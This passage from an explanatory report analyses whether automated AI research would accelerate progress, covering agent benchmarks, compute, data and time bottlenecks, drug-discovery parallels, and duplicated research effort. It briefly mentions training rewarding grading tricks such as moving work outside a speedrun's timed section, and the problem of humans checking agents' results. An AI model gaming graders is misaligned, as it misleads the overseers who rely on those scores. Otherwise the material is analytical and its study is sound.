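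Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed 40 hours to reach a certain score, the model would typically have needed about 17. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

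The quality of models' final results has improved much more slowly than their speed at reaching a good result. Measured by the score at the end of the 40 hours, the best models' performance relative to experts has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of a recent acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model check 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas. It found no component that wasn't already in the literature, either in those submissions or in the human experts'. TasteVal therefore shows that agents can beat experts at tasks that can be done well without new ideas, but it can't show which side would be better at coming up with them.

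### Why the results can all be true

In the apple-picking model, TasteVal's efficiency figure mostly reflects how quickly agents search among improvements they can already reach. Epoch's test depends much more on which improvements they can reach, because the target was a method that people needed a new idea to develop. An agent can search several times as fast as an expert and still fail to find such a method, however long it runs.

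The human effort also differs in size. An expert with 40 hours of chip time can try only a limited number of experiments, while the team behind a published method has usually worked for much longer and can draw on earlier failures. The apple-picking model predicts that agents will win at small budgets and lose at large ones. In the worked example, an agent with a reach of 0.6 is ahead of a person with the same budget until each has used about 0.9 units, and then falls behind. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports another win for agents at a small human budget. Agents running on Opus 4.8 developed better training methods for reducing faults such as deception than 28 experienced researchers did with up to eight hours each.

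Agents also depend on frequent and reliable scores. Every TasteVal task provides a score, and Chen and colleagues' agents likewise developed their methods for public benchmarks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54 times. The experts had access to scores, so the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. Still, a drop is consistent with the failures on open-ended questions.

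These tests are therefore consistent with both fast automated progress and an early slowdown. How much agents could achieve before they run out of improvements depends on how much of AI research consists of well-measured problems that existing ideas can solve. The speedrun suggests this share could be large, but its contestants could import ideas that other people had invented, and nobody has measured the share for the research that produces leading models.

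### Whether frequent releases would smooth out the jumps

Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smooth even if their model is right. Companies release models often and keep updating the software that agents work with, and people use AI in their own research between releases. Human discoveries can also give agents new improvements to find.

Suppose a company can use each new model to improve its software by 10% within two weeks, but no further. With one release a year, the software would stay the same for 50 weeks out of 52. With a release every month, it would become about three times as good in a year, and progress would look nearly smooth on a monthly chart. But more frequent releases raise the yearly total only if the jumps stay the same size. If a company divides the same advance into 12 smaller releases, progress is smoother but no faster.

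A smooth record would therefore be weak evidence against the apple-picking model. A delay in releases would be more informative. If AI systems stopped improving but kept doing research, progress would slow gradually in the growth equation as ideas got harder to find, whereas in the apple-picking model progress would drop within weeks to the pace people could sustain. A company could test this without delaying releases if it left an old agent working on one problem while giving a newer agent the same starting code.

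Newer agents also seem to take longer to run out of improvements. In TasteVal, 21% of GPT-5's attempts were still getting better after 30 of the 40 hours, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. In Prime Intellect's larger test, Fable 5's progress slowed sharply but didn't stop. It saved 280 training steps in the first day and another 284 over the following week or so. If later models keep finding improvements for months, each generation will still be making progress when the next one arrives, and the slowdowns between jumps may never become visible.

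## Compute, data, time and human work as limits on automated research

Agents that never ran out of ideas would still need chips to test them on, data and time to train the next model, and perhaps people for the tasks the agents could not do. If one of these inputs stays scarce while automated labour becomes plentiful, that input will increasingly determine how fast research goes.

### How the slowest step comes to set the pace

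Suppose a project takes 20 days, with 10 to write the code and 10 to run the experiments. If AI writes the code ten times as fast, the project takes 11 days, a speedup of 1.8 times. Experiments now take up 91% of the time. Speeding up the coding another tenfold would save less than a day, while halving the length of the experiments would save five days.

Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity formula. If research effort E combines experimental compute K with labour L, human or automated, then

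E = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. With two equally weighted inputs and an elasticity of 0.5, this simplifies to E = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L), which is the arithmetic of the 20-day project. A tenfold rise in one input raises output 1.8 times, and an unlimited rise only doubles it.

The table shows how many times larger research effort becomes when labour grows and compute doesn't, again with equal weights.

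| Elasticity | Labour up 10-fold | Labour up 100-fold | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, but the ceiling can be very high, and it rises with the scarce input. If labour were unlimited, a company that doubled its compute would double its research effort.

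The limit can shift in the same way between parts of a program. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training has two necessary parts and AI helps to improve only one. If each part initially uses half the compute, making one of them 100 times as efficient cuts the total by just under half. Progress would be fast at first, then stall until AI began to improve the other part. Some parts also have limited room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

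Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, finds that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. A field can therefore automate many tasks successfully and still gain little if the bottlenecks are strong.

### Drug discovery

Drug companies automated much of their early research decades before they had useful AI. Scannell and Bosley (2016) list some of the gains in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. The number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, because chemists learned to make many related molecules at once. From the mid-1990s, high-throughput screening, in which machines test large collections of molecules against a protein, cut the cost of such tests tenfold. DNA sequencing became more than a billion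 times faster.

As Scannell notes in a later essay for the OECD, these gains match or exceed those of computer chips. But the number of new drugs that the US regulator approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. It halved about every nine years. (The 11-fold fall that Bloom and colleagues calculated starts only in 1970.)

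Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, named this trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, spelled backwards. They proposed four main causes:

- New drugs have to be better than all the good ones already on sale, many of which are now cheap. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem.
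- Regulators tighten their rules after each safety failure and rarely relax them.
- Companies tended to respond to competition by adding staff and projects, which raised costs.
- The industry overestimated how much faster screening against single proteins would improve the chances of success in patients.

A bottleneck alone can't explain Eroom's law. In the constant-elasticity formula, making one step cheaper never lowers output. If screening had become free and nothing else had changed, drugs per dollar would have risen somewhat and then levelled off. Drugs per dollar fell instead, so something else must have become much worse.

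Scannell and Bosley object that the obvious explanation for the falling efficiency of drug research, that the easiest drugs to find have already been found, can be circular. People often have no measure of how hard the remaining drugs are to find except the falling efficiency itself. Existing drugs also make undiscovered ones less valuable without making them harder to discover.

They suggest that the tests got worse at predicting what would work in patients. They call a test's ability to predict this its predictive validity, and measure it as the correlation between molecules' scores on the test and their later results. In their model, the scores and results of all possible molecules follow a bell-shaped distribution.

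Suppose the correlation between test scores and true quality is 0.5, and a company tests 1,000 molecules and picks the one with the highest score. On average, its true quality will be 1.6 standard deviations above that of a random molecule. Testing 10,000 molecules would raise this to 1.9, but so would testing the original 1,000 with a correlation of 0.6. With a correlation of only 0.1, ten times as many tests hardly help, because the highest score is mostly due to chance.

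Scannell and Bosley got similar results when they calculated how often a chosen molecule succeeds. Over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than testing ten times as many molecules. In another calculation, a company using one test with a correlation of 0.9 had to screen 14 molecules for each success it found, compared with 70 when it used three successive tests at 0.6.

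They hypothesize that a test that predicts well leads to good drugs, after which the disease is no longer worth much research and the test is no longer needed. Companies move on to diseases for which they have only poor tests, so average validity falls while each test gets cheaper. On this view, the industry has been using up its good tests, though plenty of good molecules may remain to be found. In the model, a small fall in validity could cancel out very large gains in speed. It is harder to establish whether validity did fall, because companies seldom measure it directly.

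In AI research, small training experiments are like laboratory tests, and full-size training runs are like clinical trials. Agents could run ten times as many small experiments and gain little if the results poorly predicted what works at full size. AI companies have a large advantage over drug companies, though, because they learn within months whether a change worked at full size, while clinical trials take years.

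### Experimental compute

AI companies use a lot of compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training of models it released, while the rest went into experiments and other runs. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

More labour might replace some of this compute, since careful researchers can choose better experiments and start with small ones. But they may still have to test their best ideas in large, expensive runs. Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) tried to estimate how easily labour and compute can replace each other, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

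The method relies on how companies respond to prices. Companies spend a larger share of their budget on the input that gets cheaper if it can easily replace the other, but if the two are hard to substitute, they spend a larger share on the one that gets more expensive because they still need it.

Over the period, the share of spending on pay fell and the share on compute rose. Compute was getting much cheaper relative to researchers, so by this measure companies were moving towards the cheaper input. Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58, which means that when pay doubles relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per researcher.

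But the largest models were growing faster than compute was getting cheaper, so experiments of nearly full size were becoming more expensive relative to researchers. If research depends on the number of these experiments, the estimated elasticity is −0.10, because companies were spending more on the input whose price was rising. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

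The table gives both elasticities for the full data and for four checks.

| Data | Raw compute | Near-full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu also work out what each elasticity would mean if AI could replace human researchers and the stock of chips were fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, an intelligence explosion requires only r > 1, as in the simple growth equation. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed 1, the same condition as s × r > 1 for computer chips. If it is below 1, an explosion is possible only if β is negative, meaning that progress gets easier as software improves. They find this fairly implausible, because a constant-sized human workforce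 could then have produced an explosion without automation.

This makes the estimate of 0.89 important. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and 2.58 is above it. In practice the difference may not matter much, because an elasticity of 0.89 would rule out growth towards infinity but still allow a very large acceleration. With equal weights, unlimited labour could raise research effort roughly 300-fold before the lack of compute stopped it.

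The data are poor, as Whitfill and Wu say. They pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and their staff numbers include people who do no research. They also assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training, although the two figures may not cover the same things. Getting the ratio wrong wouldn't bias the elasticity if the true ratio had stayed constant. But a constant ratio also means that the number of full-size experiments each company could run never changed, and the second estimate depends on that number.

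Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu point out that the raw-compute version has better data but fails a basic test, because adding the size of the largest models to the calculation should not have changed the result so drastically. The main disagreement is about whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, and spending data can't settle that.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give research teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling may be too small a change to be informative. If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling one of them multiplies research effort by 1.33 at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and by 1.46 at an elasticity of 2, and few managers could tell these apart.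 Increasing one input a hundredfold would multiply research effort by about 2 at the lower elasticity and 30 at the higher.

### Smaller and cheaper experiments

If researchers could predict full-size results from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model and find that a constant factor doesn't change the condition for an intelligence explosion. A company could run more experiments from the start, but that number would stay fixed as the number of automated researchers grew. Smaller experiments could get around the compute limit only if the predictions kept improving, perhaps because AI systems became better at extrapolating than people are.

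Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, and think that more research could plausibly improve these methods. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small runs, predict quite well how one design will perform as it gets larger, but it is harder to predict whether a new design will keep its advantage. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past gain in efficiency came from changes that help more at larger sizes. One small experiment would undervalue such a change, but a series of experiments at increasing sizes might not. If a change saved 2% of the compute in a tiny run, 4% in one ten times as large and 6% in one a hundred times as large, researchers could reasonably guess that it would save even more in a full-size run.

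Experiments also need less compute as software improves. If training becomes three times as efficient, a company can train a model as good as last year's with a third of the compute and run three times as many experiments at that level. This gain disappears in Whitfill and Wu's second version because they measure experiments against the compute in the largest training run, which they hold fixed. A company that cared more about the speed of research than about the size of its next model could make that run smaller.

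Companies also keep getting more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. That growth may be slowing, because Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing only 2.5-fold a year. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If that continued while research compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the number of full-size experiments that research compute could support would fall by about a quarter every year.

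Even a strict compute limit would not necessarily make progress slower than it is today. When labour is plentiful and compute is scarce, research effort grows as fast as compute. Compute is growing 3.3-fold a year, close to the threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues assume for all research inputs in recent years, so software would keep improving at about its present pace. A shortage of compute could prevent automation from speeding up AI progress, but progress would slow only if growth in chip supply also slowed. Cunningham and colleagues think limits on power, capital or the growth of the wider economy could eventually slow it.

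### Data

Language models learned mostly from internet text, and companies then paid people to demonstrate particular tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Demonstrations have a different limit, since people may struggle to demonstrate tasks that AI already does better than they do.

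Developers get around both limits when a computer can check the answers. A model tries a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, 1,000 attempts yield about 100 correct solutions that nobody had to write. The amount of training data then depends mostly on how much compute the developer has.

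The method needs a supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, because a model that always succeeds or always fails on a problem can't learn which approaches work better. Grading also has to be reliable, or training will reward tricks such as moving work outside the timed part of a speedrun.

Much of AI research meets these conditions. Agents can change a training program, run it and see within minutes or hours whether it got faster. Chan and colleagues contrast this with fields such as biology, where feedback is often slower, noisier or more expensive. Choosing between two long-term research directions in AI is more like biology, because the result may take months to appear and may depend on many other decisions.

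Better algorithms can also get more out of the existing data. Anson Ho and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress has this effect, in which case data would not become a bottleneck. And as more people use AI, they generate more data for the next models. But there is almost no public information on what companies spend on data, so outsiders can't tell whether it is becoming scarcer.

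The data limit seems more likely to make progress uneven than to stop it. AI could get much better at the parts of AI research that a computer can check, and those improvements would feed back into research. Meanwhile, abilities that depend on scarce human examples could improve slowly.

### Long training runs and experiments in sequence

Some processes take time no matter how many researchers a company has. Chan and colleagues consider training runs, which can take three months or more, the most important of these. They found no direct evidence on how much training time limits progress. A fixed training time would set a minimum length for each research cycle, with the consequences Ord describes.

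But companies choose how long to train. A longer run allows more computation, but it uses the methods that were available when it started. Suppose software becomes three times as efficient each year, the stock of chips is fixed, and a company wants the best possible model by a certain date. The best length for the run is then 1 divided by the growth rate, or 1/ln 3 of a year, which is about 11 months. If software improved ten times as fast, the best length would be just over one month, so companies would have a reason to train for less time. Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman predicted in 2025 that the longest runs would probably stop getting longer by around 2027, even without a large acceleration.

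A company can also keep improving a model it has already trained, for instance by training it further on particular tasks or giving it better tools. Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which found that many such enhancements improved results on the relevant tests by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. If automated researchers improve the same model every week, they don't have to wait for its successor. Nobody knows how much a company can improve an old model this way before it has to train a new one.

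Experiments also take time, and researchers often need one result before they can plan the next test. Suppose a line of research needs 20 experiments in sequence. Each takes two days to run, and people need three days to interpret the result and prepare the next experiment. The series takes 100 days. AI systems that did that work instantly would reduce this to 40 days, and adding more of them would not reduce it further.

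More compute could shorten a series of experiments in which each result determines the next experiment. If each experiment has two possible results, a company can run the follow-ups to both before it knows which one it needs. Three steps of two days each then finish in two days instead of six, but they take seven experiments instead of three. The number of experiments roughly doubles with each added step, so covering ten steps this way would take 1,023. Good judgement about which result is likely would greatly reduce that number.

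Companies can therefore partly avoid the time limit, but most ways of doing so use more compute or depend on better predictions. A company short of both would have to wait. Working in parallel also has limits, even when experiments are instant.

### Work that only people can do

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, study how an economy changes when machines take over some tasks but not others. They call the remaining tasks weak links, because output depends most on the tasks done worst. In their model, either a person or a machine can do any task, but doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another.

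A company automates a task when a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The savings come later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this difference in the rate of improvement has been at least five percentage points a year in the United States. They also calculate that almost all of the growth in total factor productivity from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950. Machines would still have improved enormously at the tasks they already did, but the other tasks would have held output back.

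The model then projects future automation, including the automation of research. Growth speeds up very slowly for at least the next 75 years and eventually reaches at least 5% a year. In 2040, output is only 4% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate, which amounts to about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. In 2060, it is 19% higher.

Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks that people do. If machines eventually do everything, growth becomes explosive. If people always have to do a small set of tasks, growth falls to the slow rate at which people get better at them. In a third case, workers and the owners of machines keep receiving constant shares of income. Output per person is much the same in all three cases for 75 years, so economists during that time could not tell from growth alone which case would follow.

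Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as very preliminary. They estimated how much of each industry's work machines do by asking ChatGPT, and they call this the main weakness of their results. Their projections also rely on data about past automation and cover an economy with a lot of physical work, whereas AI research is mostly digital and AI has taken over parts of it within a couple of years. The mechanism could still apply inside an AI company, but the figures of 4% and 19% are weak evidence of how fast its research will go.

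If researchers divide their time equally between ten essential tasks and AI takes over nine at negligible cost, the same people can do ten times as much of the tenth, so research goes at most ten times as fast. If AI also takes over half of the remaining task, the limit doubles to twenty times. Automating the last few per cent of the work therefore raises the limit more than automating the first half, and a company could report that AI did 90% of its research while the rest still limited its pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* builds its model on this shrinking human share.

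It isn't clear which tasks would remain for people. Research judgement is the usual suggestion, although agents now do well on some tests of it. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, even if it takes them days. People might also stay involved because a government or the company requires them to check the work. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish being able to automate research from doing so. A rule that a person must approve every new training run could slow research even if AI could do all of it.

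### Feedback through profits and chips

The limits on compute look most severe if the stock of chips is fixed. Over several years the stock grows, because better AI earns more money to pay for chips and can also help design and make them. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors fund much of the companies' spending. If compute brings in enough revenue to buy more compute, AI can in principle keep accelerating even without better algorithms.

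Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study growth when several research sectors improve one another and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, even if no single sector meets this condition alone.

Here is an example with two sectors, software and chips. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the speed of software progress by 0.8%, measured in absolute terms. The speed has to rise by a full 1% to keep percentage growth constant, so software falls short by 0.2 and its growth slows. Chips fall short by 0.3. Now suppose a 1% improvement in either also raises the speed of progress in the other by 0.3%. With two sectors, acceleration can sustain itself if the product of the cross-effects is larger than the product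 of the shortfalls:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

Growth in both sectors therefore speeds up, although each would have slowed by itself. If the cross-effects were 0.2 instead of 0.3, their product would be 0.04 and both would slow. For more than two sectors, Davidson and colleagues put all the effects in a table, or matrix, and use its largest eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the whole system. Acceleration sustains itself if this eigenvalue is above 1.

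In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI automates all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. Growth accelerates very rapidly and becomes infinite within six years, which means the model breaks down by then. This suggests that a little automation outside software can matter a great deal.

They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough. In the ten-task example, a fixed human share of 10% limits research to ten times its old speed, but if the share halves every year, the limit doubles every year. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can accelerate despite weak links, and even become explosive if nothing remains for people to do. But they expect much slower acceleration, largely because the tasks people still do limit output even when machines do most of the work. Both results depend heavily on how quickly AI takes over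 the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow research.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain an acceleration: about 50% for software alone, 65% for AI that improves chip technology, and 80% for AI that helps to produce more chips. These figures are judgements, but their order is plausible because software progress depends on new ideas, while chip production can also grow by building more factories.

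The feedback loops that seem most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest, because they depend on new chip factories and power stations, which take years to build. Automated research could therefore speed up, slow down when it runs short of compute, and speed up again years later when more chips arrive. Someone who assessed AI during the slowdown might conclude that its potential had run out, as an observer of steam power could have in 1830.

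## Training time, duplicated work and convergence among researchers

Research slows down partly because people take years to learn what others already know, repeat one another's work, and crowd into the same topics. Replacing people with AI systems, unlike adding more chips, would change all three, sometimes for the worse.

### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argued that inventing gets harder as knowledge accumulates, because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or they can specialise more narrowly and work in teams. The microprocessor, for example, began as Ted Hoff's idea. Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, and Federico Faggin was probably the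 only person in the world who did.

Jones looked for these effects in US patents and found three trends:

- The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999.
- The age at which people first appeared on a patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.
- Inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely each decade to switch fields between one patent and the next.

The ages are the weakest part of the data. Jones found about 55,000 inventors' ages by matching names and postcodes with a public birthday website. Patents listed a postcode only if the inventor had not yet signed over the rights, so the sample overrepresents inventors who were working independently at the time.

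Teams were larger, and inventors more specialised, in fields where patents built on more earlier patents. But the average age at first patent was 29 in 31 of 36 fields. Jones's explanation is that if a field required much longer study for the same income, fewer people would enter it until the income rose. Inventors in different fields therefore study for about as long, and those in fields with more to learn each master a smaller part of their field.

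Longer training alone probably explains little of the fall in research productivity. If a research career lasts 40 years, starting 0.66 years later each decade shortens it by less than 0.2% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the US economy fell by 5.1% a year. Larger teams could explain more. If each inventor had contributed to as many patents as before, the rise in team size would have reduced patents per inventor by about 1.2% a year, roughly a quarter of the fall. Narrower expertise may also have made inventors' ideas worse, and neither figure includes that effect.

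In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge slows growth in the same way as the depletion of easy ideas, so an economist fitting the growth equation would measure both as a higher β. AI systems doing research would also face the depletion of easy ideas, but perhaps not the burden of knowledge. If the burden accounted for a quarter of the measured β, removing it would raise an r of 1.4 to about 1.9. Nobody has measured this share for AI research, and it could be much smaller in such a young field.

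### What copying a model changes

Jones starts from the fact that people can pass on a machine but not their education. A trained model can be passed on like a machine. If a company spends $1 billion on training and runs a million copies, the training costs $1,000 per copy, and the next copy needs no further training. One model can also cover several fields, so a single agent might have had the knowledge that Hoff, Mazor and Faggin had to pool.

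Jones considered whether better teaching could offset the growth of knowledge, but thought physiology probably limits how fast people learn. AI models also have to learn about discoveries made after their training, either by reading about them or through further training. But a company can do that training once and copy the result, while every human researcher has to learn the new material separately.

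Knowing the literature isn't enough to do good research. In Epoch AI's test, agents that had probably seen the paper describing a method couldn't fully match its results. Copying a model removes most of the work of passing on knowledge, but the copies also have the model's weaknesses.

### People who check the work

Someone who checks an AI system's research still has to understand it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by Grafström in which AI takes over some research tasks but creates others, such as verifying its output. Researchers in this model probably end up working more. The paper also cites an audit of medical articles that found one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023.

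An invented reference is easy to spot, but a subtle error in an experiment may take an expert days to find. Suppose an expert needs two days to check a result, and so can check about 100 a year. A company whose agents produced 10,000 results a year would need about 100 experts to check them all. It could check only the most promising results, but then it would have to trust the agents to choose which ones to submit.

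AI may also leave fewer people able to do this checking later, if fewer learn research by doing it. Castellacci and colleagues cite two experiments by Lehmann and others on students learning to program. Students who had a language model write solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked it for explanations understood more. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found that natural science teams using AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams.

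AI companies can avoid some of this burden because a computer can test many of their results, such as whether a program trains a model faster. People are still useful for noticing when a test no longer measures what they want it to.

### Duplicated work

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from a difference between manufacturing and research. Building a second identical factory doubles output, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one discovery.

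Suppose a program has 100 possible improvements and each agent finds ten at random. Ten agents would find about 65 different improvements, and 100 agents would find nearly all of them. The first tenfold increase in agents multiplies the discoveries by about 6.5, and the second by only about 1.5. If the first ten agents coordinated to search in different places, they could find all 100. If all the agents had the same blind spots and found the same ten improvements, a million agents would still find only those ten.

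In the growth equation, λ represents duplication. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets λ at three quarters, so 100 times as many researchers make progress about 32 times as fast. It also mentions that λ could fall as the number of researchers grows, if they start with the work that is easiest to divide.

Trammell's objection goes further. With any fixed λ above zero, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. But no number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes. They have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. (Long training runs and experiments that depend on earlier results set similar limits in AI research.)

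Only so many researchers, then, can usefully work at once. Trammell calls the tools that raise this limit parallelization technology. An accurate simulator would let engineers test many changes to the factory at the same time, and Anthropic's agent teams are meant to let many AI agents work on one project. Effective research effort is the smaller of the research inputs available and the amount that current tools can put to use.

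Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual predictions still hold. If it improves more slowly than inputs grow but faster than the technology being researched, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate only once.

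To see the difference, suppose that each doubling of a technology quadruples the number of automated researchers and doubles the research effort needed to maintain the same growth rate. Suppose also that λ is 1 and that the ceiling equals the initial number of researchers.

| Ceiling on useful researchers, per doubling of the technology | Growth at the start | After one doubling | After two doublings |
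|---|---|---|---|
| Rises at least fourfold | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Triples | 10% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Doubles | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Doesn't rise | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

The top three rows are Trammell's cases. The bottom row adds a case where the ceiling never rises, so growth slows no matter how many researchers the company can run.

This weakens the reply that r is above 1 for AI software. In Trammell's model, an r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 still rules one out. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than any difficulty in dividing the work, so past data contain little information about where the ceiling is. Difficulty in dividing the work could therefore slow automated research even though it had little effect on steam or electricity.

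### Coordinating AI agents

AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and account of the project, without years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects that the switch from people to machines could therefore raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. Raising it further is a research problem, subject to the same limits as other research.

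Automation could also speed up research without adding researchers. Individual agents could learn to choose better experiments much faster than people do, and they presumably wouldn't leave to found rival companies. A ceiling on the number of researchers would not directly limit either gain.

Trammell proposes an experiment to find the ceiling, the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training nanoGPT faster, and measure how far each group got in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the ceiling can rise.

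If ten agents cut training time by 3% in a day, 100 agents by 6% and 1,000 agents by 6.2%, the number of agents worth adding would level off somewhere in the hundreds. Each agent would need its own chips, since otherwise a shortage of compute would look like duplicated work. Even a careful experiment might give results that are too optimistic for the largest models. A nanoGPT speedrun takes under two minutes, so agents can fit hundreds of rounds into a day, while a full-size training run can take months.

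### Large fields and established papers

Researchers who avoid exact duplication can still converge on the same few ideas. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examines 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As fields grew, citations became more concentrated on papers that were already famous. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

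The ranking of the most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans estimate that the correlation between one year's ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same.

They suggest two reasons. Readers with too many papers to read judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, which discourages authors from straying far from those papers. New ideas also compete for attention, and if they arrive too quickly, none may gain enough followers to spread through the field.

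The table gives their estimates of how many papers are disruptive. A paper is disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing its sources. "Highly disruptive" papers are those in the top 5% across the whole dataset. The last column is the share of such papers multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers per year | Disruptive | Highly disruptive | Number highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
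| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

A field with 100 times as many papers produces only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If the number of papers measures research effort and the number of highly disruptive papers measures progress, λ is about 0.4. Between the last two rows of the table, λ is only about 0.2, so the returns to size seem to shrink as fields grow. These numbers are rough because missing references distort measures of disruption, which was also an issue in the dispute over Park and colleagues' results.

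Chu and Evans find that a field's size matters even after they allow for the passage of time, but they can't rule out other causes. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they discuss the possibility that convergence causes a field to grow, rather than the other way around. Young fields may try many approaches until they settle on a fruitful one, which then allows them to grow. In that case, convergence would be a sign of a field's success.

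AI systems would be less likely than human researchers to have too much to read. A field with 100,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each has a billion tokens to read, and Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate 10,000 times that many in a day. But a company can't test every idea its agents read about. If compute for experiments is scarce, new ideas will still compete for it, and agents that judge ideas by their resemblance to past successes would favour familiar ones, as overloaded readers do.

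### Scientists who use AI

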